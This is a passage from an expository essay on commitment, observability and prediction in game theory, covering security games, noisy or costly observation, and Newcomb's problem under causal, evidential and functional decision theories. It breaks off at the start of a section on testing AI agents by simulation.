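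The players also don't need to agree on which Nash equilibrium to play, because any defender strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another. The defender can therefore use the same rule whether or not the attacker is watching. But an attacker who doesn't know the rule has to work it out from the defender's payoffs, which an attacker who knows the rule doesn't need.

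The condition can fail for air marshals, who have to fly out and back. In one example, a marshal can cover flights 1 and 2 together or flights 3 and 4 together, and the attacker is interested only in flights 1 and 2.

| | Defender: covered, uncovered | Attacker: covered, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| Flight 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |

The defender much prefers an attack on flight 1. If the marshal covers the first pair half the time, the attacker expects 3.5 from either flight, breaks the tie in the defender's favor by attacking flight 1, and the defender gets 9.5. But if the attacker cannot see the rule, the defender has no reason to send the marshal on flights that nobody will attack. So the marshal always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

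A marshal could in principle satisfy the condition by flying one leg as a civilian. But Korzhyk and colleagues note that the marshal would then have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

The result can also fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In another of their examples, one guard protects three targets against two simultaneous attacks. The first target will attract an attack whatever the guard does, and the second is the one the defender most wants to protect. The best commitment puts the guard at the second target half the time, which is just enough to divert the other attack to the third, and the defender gets −2. If the attacker could not see the rule, the defender would move the guard from the second target, which no longer attracts attacks, to the first. The other attack would then return to the second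 target, and the defender would get −10.

Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With one attack and guards who had to cover two or three targets together, the best commitment was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games. With two or three attacks, this happened much more often.

### A follower who sees the rule only some of the time

A defender may not know whether the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk and colleagues model this by letting the attacker see the defender's rule with probability p_obs, which the defender knows. If a best commitment is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy for every value of p_obs. Otherwise, the defender's equilibrium strategy depends on p_obs.

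The recurring game shows how. The leader gets 1 + p, plus 2 whenever the follower goes right. By playing top with probability 2/3 instead of always, the leader gives up 1/3 but gains 2 from each follower who sees the rule and therefore goes right. Followers who don't see it do not react. The mixture is therefore the leader's best choice as soon as

2 · p_obs > 1/3,

that is, when the follower sees the rule more than one time in six. Below that, the leader always plays top and gets 2.

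When p_obs, the probability that the follower sees the rule, is above one in six, the leader gets between 5/3 + 2 · p_obs and 11/3. The exact value depends on what an uninformed follower does, since that follower expects the 2/3 mixture and is indifferent between left and right. The leader's payoff is therefore not fixed even when the follower sees the rule 99 per cent of the time. If the edge always transmits the rule, there is no uninformed follower and the leader gets exactly 11/3.

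*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an algorithm for these games and an example of what can happen near certainty. In the example, the leader chooses up or down, and the follower has four replies.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| **Down** | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

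If the follower always sees the rule, the leader can commit to playing up with probability 8/9. The follower then goes far left, and the leader gets 9 1/9. Committing to down with probability 8/9 is equally good for the leader because the follower then goes far right.

Suppose the follower sees the rule 99 per cent of the time. If the leader always used the first rule, a follower who couldn't see it would also go far left. The leader could then switch to the mirror-image rule. Switching would earn the leader the same against a follower who sees the rule, but 9 8/9 against one who doesn't and still goes far left. In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between the two rules.

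In the diagram, C is the rule the leader drew and Π_C is the coin toss that picked it. The follower usually sees C as it would an ordinary action, but it does not see Π_C and never learns in advance which rule the coin will pick.

Attackers may also see only part of a defender's behaviour. For example, they might be able to count uniformed patrols but not undercover officers. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies games in which the leader can effectively commit only to the parts of its behaviour that the follower can observe.

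### Estimating the rule from past actions

So far, the follower has either known the rule exactly or not seen it at all. An attacker who watches checkpoints sees only a sample of the placements the rule produces. Pita and colleagues report how often the police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two successive weeks. The percentages are consistent with 21 placements a week, which gives these counts.

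| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Week 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who watched only the first week would conclude that the police never use checkpoint 4. The rule may have changed between weeks, but random draws from a single rule could plausibly differ this much.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees N actions drawn independently from the leader's rule and responds as if the observed frequencies were the rule itself. In the diagram, N past actions replace the edge from C to D2, each with an arrow from C and an observation edge into D2.

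In the recurring game, the leader's best commitment is exactly at the follower's tie. If the leader plays top with probability 2/3, the follower's estimate comes out above 2/3 about half the time, and the follower then goes left. The leader's payoff is about

1/2 · 11/3 + 1/2 · 5/3 = 8/3,

or 2.67. That is less than the 3 it would get by committing to bottom for certain. More data does not solve the problem. The estimate gets closer to 2/3, but it still falls on the wrong side about half the time.

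The leader can protect itself against errors in the follower's estimate by playing top less often. The table shows what the leader earns from each approach if the follower goes right whenever its estimate is at most 2/3.

| Past actions the follower has seen | Leader's payoff at p = 2/3 | A safer p | Leader's payoff at the safer p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.35 | 3.30 |
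| 100 | 2.63 | 0.55 | 3.53 |
| Limit of many | 2.67 | approaching 2/3 | approaching 3.67 |

With 100 observations and p = 0.55, the follower misjudges which side of 2/3 the rule is on about 1% of the time. Even ten observations are enough for a mixture to beat the best pure commitment.

Muthukumar and Sahai prove general versions of both findings. Suppose the leader has two actions and the best commitment is a mixture at which the leader's payoff jumps. If the leader commits to that mixture, the loss from sampling does not disappear as N grows. A leader who moves the rule a suitable distance away from the tie can get close to the ideal payoff, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They also show that the leader can't gain much by confusing the follower, since no rule beats the ideal payoff by more than an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

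Pure rules and commitments in zero-sum games are safe without adjustment. A pure rule produces the same action every time, so any sample reveals it if the follower observes without error. In a zero-sum game, a follower who misjudges the rule can only help the leader or leave the leader's payoff unchanged. In the two-terminal example, the 2/3 rule gives the defender an expected loss of 4/3 whichever terminal the attacker chooses, so the attacker's estimate of the rule doesn't matter.

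Most patrol games have neither protection. Korzhyk and colleagues' result doesn't provide one, because it identifies the defender's best rule against an attacker who either knows that rule or plays a Nash equilibrium, and an attacker who relies on a sample does neither.

Suppose the attacker still values the two terminals at 4 and 2, but the defender would now lose 10 from a successful attack on the smaller one. Guarding the larger terminal two thirds of the time is both the best commitment and the Nash strategy, but the defender's loss still depends on how the attacker chooses between the terminals.

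| Attacker | Share of attacks on the larger terminal | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule and breaks ties in the defender's favour | all | 4/3 |
| Knows nothing and plays the Nash equilibrium | 5/7 | 20/7 |
| Estimates the rule from many observations | about 1/2 | about 4 |

The defender can avoid most of the loss from sampling by guarding the larger terminal only 60 per cent of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 1.6 there and 1.2 at the smaller terminal, so a well-informed attacker will nearly always choose the larger one, and the defender loses about 1.6.

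Muthukumar and Sahai's simulations suggest that such cases are common. In random security games with five targets, the usual best commitment did much worse on average than the adjusted one, even when the attacker had many observations. The edge from C to D2 in these games is therefore a good guide to what a defender can achieve with a slightly different rule, but not to the exact rule the defender should use.

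People may not estimate frequencies in this way, however. Korzhyk and colleagues describe experiments in which people played the attacker after seeing a limited number of the defender's choices. The defender did best with a strategy designed for attackers who hold on to an initial guess that all options are equally likely. A leader could benefit from this bias in the recurring game. If the follower's estimate moved a fifth of the way from the true p toward 1/2, the leader could play top almost 71 per cent of the time and earn about 3.71, more than the 11/3 it gets from a follower who knows the rule.

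### A small chance of misreading the move

The follower above takes the evidence at face value. Muthukumar and Sahai assume that it doesn't know the leader's payoffs, so it has little other information to use. A follower that knows the payoffs can also predict what the leader will do, and may trust this prediction more than what it observes.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, considers a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the move with a small chance of error. He finds that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

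Suppose that in the version of the recurring game where the follower sees the leader's move, the follower misreads top as bottom, or bottom as top, with probability e. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays bottom, however small e is. In such an equilibrium, the follower would treat any sighting of top as a mistake and go right anyway, so the leader could play top and get 4 instead of 3.

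Without noise, the follower's plan to go left after top deters the leader from playing top, and it doesn't lower the follower's payoff because the follower never sees top. With noise, the follower sometimes sees top even if the leader always plays bottom, and going left would then be a mistake. In the only remaining pure equilibrium, the leader plays top and the follower goes left whatever it sees, which gives the leader 2.

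van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this conclusion depends on ruling out random play. They show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

To find it in the recurring game, let the leader play bottom with probability b. The follower goes right after seeing bottom, and goes right with probability r after seeing top. For the follower to randomise after seeing top, left and right must be equally good. Left pays 1 if the leader really played top, and right pays 2 if it played bottom, so

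(1 − b)(1 − e) = 2be.

With e = 0.1, this gives b = 9/11. The leader must also be indifferent between its two moves. The follower goes right with probability e + (1 − e)r after top and (1 − e) + er after bottom, so the leader's two payoffs are

top: 2 + 2[e + (1 − e)r]

bottom: 1 + 2[(1 − e) + er].

These are equal at r = 3/8, where both are 2.875. In general, the leader gets 3 − e/(1 − 2e) in this equilibrium, which exists for error rates e up to 1/4. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader gets about 2.99.

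The leader occasionally plays top in this equilibrium, so a follower who sees top has to consider that the leader may really have played it. The follower's response makes top just unattractive enough that the leader plays bottom most of the time. But the same game has two other equilibria.

| Probability that the leader plays bottom | Follower after seeing "bottom" | Follower after seeing "top" | Leader's payoff |
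|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | left | 2 |
| 1/19 | right with probability 5/8 | left | 2.125 |
| 9/11 | right | right with probability 3/8 | 2.875 |

An exact observation edge therefore approximates a slightly noisy one well only if the players reach the last of these equilibria. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show that also in games with more players, for all but exceptional payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a little noise, though that outcome may involve mixed strategies.

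Bagwell's argument also applies to a follower that reads a rule instead of a move. If the follower is certain that the leader has committed to p = 2/3, and its reading can be wrong, it will dismiss a reading of p = 1 as an error. The leader can then choose p = 1.

Korzhyk and colleagues cite work by Maggi from 1998 showing that the leader's advantage can reappear, even with pure strategies, when the leader has private information. If the leader's best move depends on something only it knows, the follower cannot predict the move and so has a reason to pay attention to what it sees.

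### Paying to look

Watching an airport takes time and carries a risk of arrest. A follower may decide not to look at the leader's move, even if looking would reveal it perfectly and the time and risk were small.

*The Paradox of Commitment* (2014), a post on a game theory blog, works through the argument for a game with the same structure as the recurring one. If the follower expects the leader to play bottom, it will go right whether or not it looks, so looking is a waste of money, however small the cost. But if the follower never looks, they are playing the game with a hidden move, where the leader gets only 2. The post concludes that this outcome is the only equilibrium.

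That conclusion is too strong because, like Bagwell's, it overlooks random play. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by c, and the leader plays top with probability c and bottom otherwise. The follower looks half the time and otherwise goes right without looking. Looking gains the follower 1 when the leader has played top, so the expected gain is c, which exactly offsets the loss. The leader gets 3 from bottom and an average of 3 from top, which yields 2 if the follower looks and 4 if not. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the leader keeps the full value of its pure commitment. This works for any c up to 2/3.

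Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that random play doesn't preserve the value of commitment in many standard games, including common models of firms that compete on quantity or price. If looking has any small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader. With linear demand, for example, a leading firm has a single best output for any given chance that its rival looks, so it has no reason to randomise, and the rival can predict its output without paying to see it.

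The mixed commitment in the recurring game fails in the same way. Suppose the leader can choose any p, and the follower can pay c to learn p but never sees the move. If the follower looks with probability greater than 1/6, the leader's best rule is p = 2/3. If the probability is lower, the best rule is p = 1, and at exactly 1/6 the two rules are equally good. Left is a best response to both rules, so the follower loses nothing by going left without looking. It therefore won't pay any positive price to learn p, and the leader plays top and gets 2.

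Being able to commit to mixtures therefore hurts the leader here, because a leader who could commit only to top or bottom would still have the equilibrium worth 3. Under the best mixture, the follower gains nothing by knowing the rule, so it has no reason to find out. When the follower saw the rule at random, a one-in-six chance of seeing it was enough to support the mixture, but no follower would give up any payoff for that chance.

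An edge from C to D2 leaves out this problem because the follower receives the rule without deciding to read it. To include the problem, the diagram needs another decision for the follower, whether to look, and the follower's payoff has to include the cost of looking. Someone who has to pay to test an AI agent faces the same decision.

Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. They use quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. A simpler kind of mistake shows why imperfect rationality helps. Suppose the leader accidentally plays top 5 per cent of the time when it intends to play bottom, and looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. The follower gains 0.05 on average by looking, so it looks every time. The leader then does best to aim for bottom, which gives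 it an average payoff of 0.95 · 3 + 0.05 · 2 = 2.95.

*The Paradox of Commitment* suggests several other reasons why followers look in practice. They may be curious, suspect that the leader is an opportunist, or have paid for the observation in advance. The leader's behaviour may also depend on circumstances that the follower can't see. For a mixed commitment in the recurring game, this uncertainty has to include rules on both sides of p = 2/3, since otherwise the same reply is always best.

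The Los Angeles police create some of this uncertainty themselves. ARMOR lets officers force or forbid particular checkpoints when they have specific intelligence, and warns them if their changes differ too much from the computed mixture. An attacker who could reproduce ARMOR's calculations would still have to watch the roads to learn how often officers override it.

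## Newcomb's predictor as an observer of a decision rule

Someone watching an airport learns about a rule from the actions the rule has already produced. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor works out what an agent will do before the agent has done anything.

The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-box") or only the opaque one ("one-box"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor has been right in 99 per cent of past cases.

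| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Take only the opaque box** | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take only the opaque box average 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000, while agents who take both average 0.99 · $1,000 + 0.01 · $1,001,000 = $11,000.

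The leader's payoffs in the recurring game have the same form as those in Newcomb's problem. Top corresponds to two-boxing, bottom corresponds to one-boxing, and the follower going right corresponds to the box being full. The leader always gets 1 more from top, and 2 more if the follower goes right. Suppose the follower cannot see the leader's move but predicts it with accuracy R, and goes right only when it predicts bottom. Leaders who play bottom then average 1 + 2R and those who play top average 4 − 2R, so bottom players do better if R is above 3/4. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better as soon as R exceeds 50.05 per cent, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

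### Where the arrow to the prediction starts

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the problem with three object-level variables: the agent's decision D, the prediction P and the money U. Arrows run from D and P into U. No arrow runs from D to P, because the act comes too late to affect the prediction, and none runs from P to D, because the agent does not see the prediction. The two are connected only through the mechanism variables:

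D ← Π_D → Θ_P → P.

Π_D is the agent's decision rule, and Θ_P is the distribution that governs the prediction. The rule affects both the act and the prediction, so they usually match.

Hammond and colleagues allow added arrows only into decision rule variables, so they would not permit Π_D → Θ_P. But if the predictor is an agent and the prediction is its decision, Θ_P becomes the predictor's decision rule, and the arrow is the same as Π1 → Π2, which runs from a leader's rule to a follower's. The agent choosing the boxes is then the leader even though it acts last, like the incumbent in the entry game.

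### A predictor facing a mixed rule

An agent might also randomise, one-boxing with probability q. If the predictor knows q but not how the draw will come out, and predicts the likelier act, it fills the box whenever q is above 1/2. An agent that one-boxes 51 per cent of the time then always finds the million and averages $1,000,490. The leader in the recurring game used the same trick when it played top two thirds of the time. The trick fails if the predictor can foresee the draw.

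*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor that reads the agent's rule and then makes its own random draw. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

q(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

With the payoffs above, the agent's average winnings are linear in q, so no mixture beats both pure rules. One-boxing every time is best if α is above 0.5005. Even at α = 1, the predictor is right only half the time about an agent that tosses a coin, because it knows the agent's rule but not how the coin will land.

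A predictor could also simulate the agent several times and combine the results. Neal (2026) finds in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the agent may again do best to randomise if the simulations are somewhat unreliable.

### When the agent can see the million

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full.

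A simpler wording, in which the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box, creates a loop like the one in the entry game. The prediction responds to the act (D → P), and the act can respond to the prediction (P → D), because the agent sees whether the box is full. An agent with the rule "one-box only if the million is absent" makes every prediction false, because it two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty. Nobody could predict this agent with 99 per cent accuracy. The opposite rule, "one-box only if the million is present", makes every prediction true, so the predictor's accuracy does not determine whether the box is full.

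In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) deals with both problems by adding conditions. Agents whose rules would defeat the prediction are not allowed to take the boxes. If either prediction would come true, the predictor leaves the box empty.

MacDermott and colleagues instead let the prediction depend on the rule, specifically on what it prescribes after the agent sees the million. The arrows are Π_D → Θ_P → P → D and Π_D → D, which form no loop. Every rule now has a definite value, including the one that made all predictions false.

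| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Average winnings at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| two-box | one-box | $10,010 |
| two-box | two-box | $11,000 |
| one-box | one-box | $990,000 |
| one-box | two-box | $990,010 |

An agent that two-boxes whatever it sees gets $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong, an average of $11,000. An agent committed to one-boxing when it sees the million gets the million 99 per cent of the time. When the predictor has wrongly left the box empty, this agent can still take the $1,000, which adds $10 to its average. Under Meacham's conditions, the second agent would get only $1,000, because either prediction would come true and the predictor, being stingy, would leave the box empty. To get the million, the agent would need to be committed to leaving the $1,000 behind even when the other box was empty.

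In the version based on the rule, the predictor has to know how the agent would respond to seeing a full box, even though the agent may never see one. If the predictor predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, so the prediction is never tested. Similarly, the entrant that stayed out because of the rule "fight if entered" never tested whether the incumbent would fight.

### What each decision theory varies

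Decision theories disagree about these problems because they calculate an option's expected payoff in different ways. MacDermott and colleagues express these differences as operations on the mechanised graph. They give decisions probability distributions, which a MAID leaves out, so that it makes sense to condition on a decision as well as intervene on it.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best causal effect. It evaluates

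E[U | do(D = d), Obs],

where Obs is what the agent has observed and "do" marks an intervention. Intervening on D cuts the arrow from Π_D to D, so the act provides no information about the prediction. If the opaque box is full with probability f, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000f and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The agent two-boxes in both versions. (One sentence in the paper has it one-boxing in the transparent version, but the paper's table gives the right verdict.)

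Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It evaluates

E[U | D = d, Obs],

which conditions on the act and leaves the arrows in place. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing rule, which is evidence that the predictor filled the box. In the original problem the agent therefore compares $990,000 with $11,000 and one-boxes. In the transparent version it already knows what the predictor did, so its act provides no further news, and it two-boxes.

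Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and choose the output with the best results. MacDermott and colleagues represent this as

E[U | do(Π_D = π)].

The intervention is on the rule, so it changes both the act and the prediction. When the agent compares rules, it also ignores what it has observed, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. It one-boxes in both versions.

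An agent that chooses a rule rather than an action must also be updateless to one-box after seeing the million. If it compares rules on the assumption that the million is there, it still finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

Functional decision theory also uses a broader notion of causation, in which changing a rule changes the output of the same computation wherever it runs. This makes no difference in either Newcomb problem but matters when agents face copies of themselves. Varying the two features separately gives six theories.

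| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | conditions on the act and the observation | one-box | two-box |
| Causal | intervenes on the act, given the observation | two-box | two-box |
| Updateful functional | as causal, with the broader notion of causation | one-box | two-box |
| Updateless evidential | conditions on the rule | one-box | one-box |
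| Updateless causal | intervenes on the rule | one-box | one-box |
| Functional | intervenes on the rule, with the broader notion of causation | one-box | one-box |

All three updateless theories one-box on seeing the million, and none of the others do.

### How a predictor differs from a lesion

An earlier event can correlate with an act without being a prediction of it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, so the stakes match those in Newcomb's problem.

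In the standard analysis of the smoking lesion problem, an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes because refusing would not remove the lesion. A functional agent also smokes, although it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

To show that the two problems differ even by causal standards, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent the chance to commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its prediction, or to commit to refusing cigarettes before any cancer has spread. The agent would eagerly accept the first offer, because it makes getting the million far more likely, and reject the second, because it does nothing for the agent's health.

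In a mechanised graph, the arrow runs from the lesion to the agent's rule but from the agent's rule to the predictor, so the predictor observes the rule and the lesion does not.

### Does the predictor create a commitment?

The predictor provides only half of a commitment. It knows the agent's rule before it fills the boxes, but it doesn't stop the agent from reconsidering in front of them. An agent who would still take one box after reconsidering gets the million without any outside device, and the dispute is about whether taking one box at that point is rational.

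Causal decision theorists usually answer that it would not. Meacham quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of the theory, who replied that someone who reliably rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. On this view, the million is part of the agent's circumstances, like an inheritance, so receiving it does not show that leaving $1,000 behind was wise.

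The post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the reply more precise by separating a disposition from the choice it leads to. Rachel, who two-boxes, may envy the disposition of Irene, who one-boxes, because that disposition put a million dollars in Irene's box. But Rachel doesn't envy the choice to leave the $1,000. She would most like to have Irene's disposition while the predictor is looking, and then take both boxes. The committed leader in the recurring game would similarly like to switch to top once the follower has gone right.

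Planning to one-box until the predictor leaves and then take both boxes is unlikely to work against a good predictor, because that plan is a disposition to two-box and the predictor is trying to predict the act. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point to deny that the problem is unfair. They accept that someone could invent a predictor who rewards agents for always choosing the alphabetically first option, and that this wouldn't make the alphabet a good guide to action. But Newcomb's predictor gives the million to any agent that predictably takes one box, however the agent reaches that decision.

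Their argument answers the charge of unfairness better than it answers the point about the $1,000, which the agent can still take whatever the predictor has done. Both sides can agree on which rule an agent should want to have. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes one-boxing as optimal *ex ante*, meaning that the agent would have wanted to commit to it before the problem began. The two sides disagree about whether this gives an agent that made no such commitment a reason to one-box now.

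### Acting as one would have bound oneself

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it would leave the agent better off. His example has two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help now and could return it next week, but he is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning it. His neighbour will help only if she believes he will return the favour. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so to get her help he must sincerely intend to return it.

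If the farmer thinks it rational to do whatever is best for him at the time, he knows he won't help next week, so he can't sincerely say that he will. He harvests alone and ends up worse off. Gauthier concludes that one should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including both the actions it recommends and those it makes possible. If the farmer's way of deliberating leads him to honour his assurances, he can sincerely give them.

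An opponent could say that the farmer has good reason to make himself irrational, but that keeping his word is still irrational. Gauthier replies that an account of rationality shouldn't defeat its own aim if another account avoids this. He holds that keeping an assurance is rational only if the agent still expects to do better by honouring it than if they had never given it.

The neighbour is an ordinary kind of predictor, and Gauthier's standard favours one-boxing for the same reason it favours returning her help. However, the farmer gives his assurance before she decides, so he has a chance to settle what he will do while his decision can still influence her. An agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem in front of the boxes has had no such chance.

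Meacham considers a "Binding Principle", under which a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This would excuse evidential decision theory in the transparent problem, since an evidential agent would bind itself to one-boxing before seeing the boxes if it could. The principle would not always excuse causal decision theory. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, a causal agent would see no point in binding itself and would still two-box.

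Meacham rejects the principle, because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem with more options, and doing well in that problem does not help an agent that lacks them. He describes a theory that tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. It ranks complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision problem, by their "cohesive expected utility":

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w).

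The sum is over possible outcomes w, where iu(w) is the value the agent initially placed on w and ic(w : s) is its initial probability for w under strategy s. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes in its current situation, without needing an earlier plan or special willpower.

The probabilities in this formula can be evidential or causal. With causal probabilities, the problem of the early predictor returns, because no strategy can affect a prediction made before the agent existed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find a similar limit for a causal agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure. It would prepare itself for problems that begin after the rewrite, but not for those that began earlier.

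In their example, a blackmailer has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Before the blackmailer decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. But the blackmailer is studying the original code, and a causal agent reasons that a rewrite can't change what that code does. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and the blackmailer correctly predicts that it will pay.

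### Spohn's case for one-boxing by causal standards

Spohn (2012), who had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theorists should one-box. He distinguishes the act of taking the boxes, B, from the decision to take them, B\*, a state of mind that includes the agent's beliefs, desires and intention.

An earlier analysis by the philosopher Ellery Eells assumed that some hidden factor X caused both the decision and the prediction, so that X → B\* → B and X → P. An agent that knows its own decision then learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, and it should two-box. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause:

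P ← B\* → B.

In this diagram, deciding to one-box causes the predictor to fill the box. No cause runs backwards in time, and one-boxing is best by ordinary causal reasoning.

Spohn's argument is clearest in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You have no reason to drink if you leave the decision until noon, but if you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and the money outweighs the illness. Spohn adds that truly deciding includes refusing to reconsider.

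With that addition, Spohn's decision satisfies both parts of the definition of commitment, since the agent cannot revise it and the predictor learns of it. An agent that can still settle such a decision while the predictor is watching should plausibly one-box, but it is less clear that someone who has just walked up to the boxes can still do so. Spohn suggests that such people were committed all along without having thought about it, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment. He compares this to the belief that no polar bears live in Africa, which most people hold without having considered it. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak point of his account.

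Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion, even after the predictor has filled the boxes. He specifies that the agent has ample time to think at that point, and argues that the agent should take both boxes in realistic cases, where the predictor is better than chance but far from perfect.

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts in detail, so the agent could not tell whether it was the real person or the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. Suppose the simulated agent also wants the real one to be rich. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so a causal agent should one-box if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

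### Whether the prediction follows a change of rule

A predictor with an excellent record might not be responding to the agent's rule at all. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this the central question. He imagines a policymaker who can choose which decision theory everyone follows, for example through education, and wants people to end up with as much money as possible. His causal model includes an arrow from an agent's decision theory to the prediction, and he measures its strength by

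Δ = Pr(two-boxing predicted, if everyone follows causal decision theory) − Pr(two-boxing predicted, if everyone follows evidential decision theory).

If x is the small prize and z the large one, causal decision theory does better if and only if

Δ < x/z.

This assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to one-box. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so the policymaker should prefer causal decision theory only if switching everyone to it would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points.

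We cannot infer Δ from the predictor's track record. Suppose that half of all agents went to a northern school, where 99 per cent of graduates one-box, and half to a southern school, where 99 per cent two-box. A predictor that looks only at where the agent studied is right 99 per cent of the time. If the policymaker now changes how everyone decides, their schooling stays the same, and so do the predictions. A predictor that studies the agent's current reasoning could have the same track record but adjust its predictions after the change.

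| | Predictor checks the school | Predictor studies the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 99% | 99% |
| Δ | 0 | 0.98 |
| Average if everyone one-boxes | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Average if everyone two-boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor that checks schools resembles the firm that did not know about the secret lottery, because both keep applying a rule that suited the old population. The case also resembles the lesion case, because whatever made the schools different affects both the agent's rule and the prediction. An agent who knew its own school and the predictor's method would learn nothing about the box's contents from its choice, so it should take both boxes even under evidential decision theory.

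Sjölander's condition compares theories that a policymaker might promote. If Δ is large, the policymaker should want people to follow a theory other than causal decision theory. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes, whatever Δ is, because on that theory someone already facing them has no reason to leave the $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning decision rules to agents at random to obtain the model that updateless causal decision theory needs. If the predictor's forecasts follow the assigned rules, then the rule influences the predictor, as the arrow Π_D → Θ_P represents. For ordinary causal decision theory, the experimenter would instead assign acts in a way that the predictor could not foresee. MacDermott and colleagues know of no such procedure for functional decision theory, because nobody has worked out how to change a computation's output everywhere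 at once and observe the results.

The result would depend on when the experimenter assigned the rules. A predictor that scans agents on Monday can respond to a rule they adopted on Sunday. It can respond to a rule they adopt on Tuesday only if it predicted on Monday that they would adopt it.

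## An AI agent that can be tested before it is trusted

An AI agent is a program, so anyone with a copy can run it before dealing with it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulations that reveal only how likely each action is.

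The example is a trust game. Bob sends a robot to offer Alice an investment. If she lends the robot $100,000, it will make a $40,000 profit. It can then cooperate by returning her money with half the profit, or defect by keeping her money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
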